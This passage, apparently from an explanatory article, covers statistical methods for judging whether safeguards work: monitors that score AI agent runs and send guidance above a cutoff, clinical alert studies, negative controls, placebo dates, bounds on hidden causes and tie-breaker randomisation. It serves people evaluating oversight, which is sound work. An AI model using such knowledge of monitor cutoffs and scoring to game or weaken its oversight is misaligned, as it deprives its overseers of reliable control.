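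Suppose a monitor scores each run twice. If the first score reaches the cutoff, the monitor sends guidance, which may lower the second score. Some runs whose highest score is just above the cutoff would have scored much higher the second time without guidance. There are no such runs just below the cutoff, because those runs received no guidance that could have lowered their scores. Comparing the two groups therefore makes the guidance look worse than it is, because the group above the cutoff includes riskier runs.

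In one of Hait's examples, an alert that reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to increase it by 1 point. Collecting more data or looking only at cases closer to the cutoff doesn't remove the error.

Using the first score gives a correct estimate, provided that early and late alerts have the same effect. In Hait's example, half of the cases with a first score just below the cutoff get an alert later, so the risk at the cutoff falls by only 2 points. Dividing this by the jump in the probability of an alert, 0.5, gives the correct effect of 4 points. Evaluators should therefore save every score and the time of every alert.

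Hait doesn't claim that Gallo and colleagues' result is wrong. Gallo and colleagues had raised the possibility themselves, and found that patients near the cutoff usually reached their highest score around when they first crossed it.

### Looking for an effect where there should be none

An evaluator can test a design on a *negative control*, which is something the safeguard couldn't have influenced. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the treatment must not affect the negative control, but the hidden causes that could distort the main result must affect it.

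Suppose errors in outgoing emails fall by 5 points after a developer installs a guardrail that checks only emails. Errors in the agent's spreadsheets could serve as a negative control, because a better model would probably reduce both. If spreadsheet errors also fall by 5 points, the guardrail probably caused little of the drop in email errors.

Finding no change in the spreadsheets is reassuring only if the estimate is precise. An interval from −6 to 5 points would not rule out a false effect as large as the one in the emails. Two hidden causes could also cancel each other out. Bots and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what will count as no effect. According to a review they cite, only 4.3% of 184 papers explained why their negative control should share the main comparison's biases.

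Dates on which nothing changed, or placebo dates, provide a similar check. The vendor of micro1's model launched a new version on 23 April, but Zara kept using the old one. Zara's adjusted score changed by only 0.02 standard deviations around that date, compared with 0.20 around micro1's release on 12 April. The rate of critical failures, however, rose by 4.0 points around the vendor's launch and 4.7 around micro1's release. The two comparisons shared some batches, so micro1's release may have affected both. To avoid this overlap, a placebo date has to be well away from any real change.

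Gallo and colleagues ran their analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated without showing them to doctors. Bad outcomes were 2.7 points more common just above the cutoff, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1, so the score itself is unlikely to produce a false reduction of 10 points. But this check can't detect the problem Hait describes, because an alert that nobody sees can't change a patient's later scores.

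### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

No check can rule out every hidden cause, but an evaluator can calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest case,

false effect = change in how common the cause is × its effect on the outcome.

Suppose an agent's success rate rises by 6 percentage points after a safeguard is introduced, and its success rate is 30 points higher on easy tasks than on hard ones. A shift toward easy tasks could explain the whole rise only if their share grew by 20 points. The developer may be able to say whether that is plausible.

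The same calculation helps with Zara. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% during the spring. To explain the entire improvement of 0.53 standard deviations, those interviews would have to score 5.3 standard deviations higher than others, which isn't credible. How candidates found the jobs changed more. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44% for those posted in August. If the mix of interviews changed as much, candidates without a referral would have to score about 1.5 standard deviations higher to explain the whole improvement. That is unlikely, but a difference of 0.5 would explain a third of it. Other changes, such as in candidates' internet connections, could also have contributed.

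Hait gives a similar limit on the error in regression discontinuity when alerts can only lower later scores. In one example, 20% of the cases just above the cutoff are there only because an alert lowered a later score. If their risk without treatment differs from that of cases just below the cutoff by at most 10 points, the error can't exceed 2 points.

### Keep it, remove it or randomise it?

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a safeguard's effect is large enough to justify its cost. micro1 paid its reviewers about $7,800 a month. In September, the firm received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have at May's ratio of interview to technical tickets. If a ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, it must have caused at least 73%. The required share is probably higher, because the calculation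 leaves out the engineers' time and September was a favourable month. Still, a manager who knows how the engineers chose their repairs may be able to judge whether 18% is realistic.

Keeping a safeguard on weak evidence makes sense when it takes few resources to run, rarely disrupts good runs and guards against irreversible harm. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the evidence for a change should grow with the harm it could do, the number of people it reaches and the difficulty of undoing it. The same rule applies to removing a safeguard. Finding no effect at the cutoff isn't enough to justify removal, because the safeguard may still help in the riskiest runs. A developer who suspects a monitor is useless could raise its cutoff in small steps, check the results each time, and decide beforehand which results would reverse the change.

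Randomisation is worthwhile when the decision depends on the size of the effect and a plausible hidden cause could account for most of it, but the developer doesn't have to randomise every run. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, recommend treating the highest-scoring cases, leaving the lowest alone and randomising those in between. If scores are spread evenly and the outcome follows a straight line on each side, a fully randomised trial needs a quarter as many cases as regression discontinuity for the same precision, and randomising only the middle half needs about 43% as many. In the worked example, randomising guidance for the 2,400 runs with scores from 74 to 86 would cut the margin of error from about 8 points to 4, while every run with a higher score would still get guidance.
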